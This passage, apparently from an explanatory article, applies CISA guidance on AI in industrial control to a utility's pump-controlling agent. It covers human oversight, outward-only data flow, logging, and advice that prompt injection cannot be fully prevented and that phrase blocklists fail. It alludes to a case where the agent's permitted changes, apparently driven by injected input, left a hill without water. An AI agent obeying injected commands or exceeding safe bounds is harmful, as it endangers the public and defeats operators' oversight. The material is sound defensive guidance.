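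The guidance advises operators to consider first whether an established tool would do the job. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial environments, because they can be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before staff notice it. According to the guidance, language models typically run on business networks, possibly using data exported from the plant, while the AI closer to the machinery is mostly predictive. An agent with a tool that changes pump set-points would be an exception.

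Several of its requests bear directly on the failures above.

| Failure | What the guidance asks for |
|---|---|
| A permitted action does harm | Safe operating bounds, and thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control |
| A reading is false | Output from alternative sensors, and staff who can check the AI's results with other instruments or their own senses |
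| The agent's account reaches too much | Data pushed out of the plant's network to the AI, without persistent access back in |
| Nobody can tell who made a change | Logs that distinguish the AI's identity from those of users and other machines |
| Staff stop paying attention | Few false alarms, training in manual operation, and clear procedures for intervening |

The utility's agent, as described so far, would not meet several of these. Its service account has standing access to every pump, its only limit was originally the pumps' rated range, and it relies on a single sensor. Meeting the request for data to flow only outwards would mean removing the agent's pump tool and having a person or a conventional controller make the changes.

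CISA recognises that relying on AI can erode staff skills and attention, and warns that false alarms add to operators' workload. Its guidance still depends heavily on human oversight, and each organisation has to work out how many decisions its staff can judge properly. The example of the 60 nightly approvals suggests that a utility should settle this number first, then design the rules to keep approvals below it.

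David C's post, which appeared five days later, adds advice on prompt injection itself. He says security teams and the managers who own the risk should know that no product can remove it completely, and should be wary of any that claims to stop it. He also warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. He advises operators to record enough to recognise an attack, possibly including everything the model reads and writes as well as its tool calls. At the utility, that record would have to include the sensor readings, because without them an engineer investigating why the hill had no water would find only a series of permitted changes.
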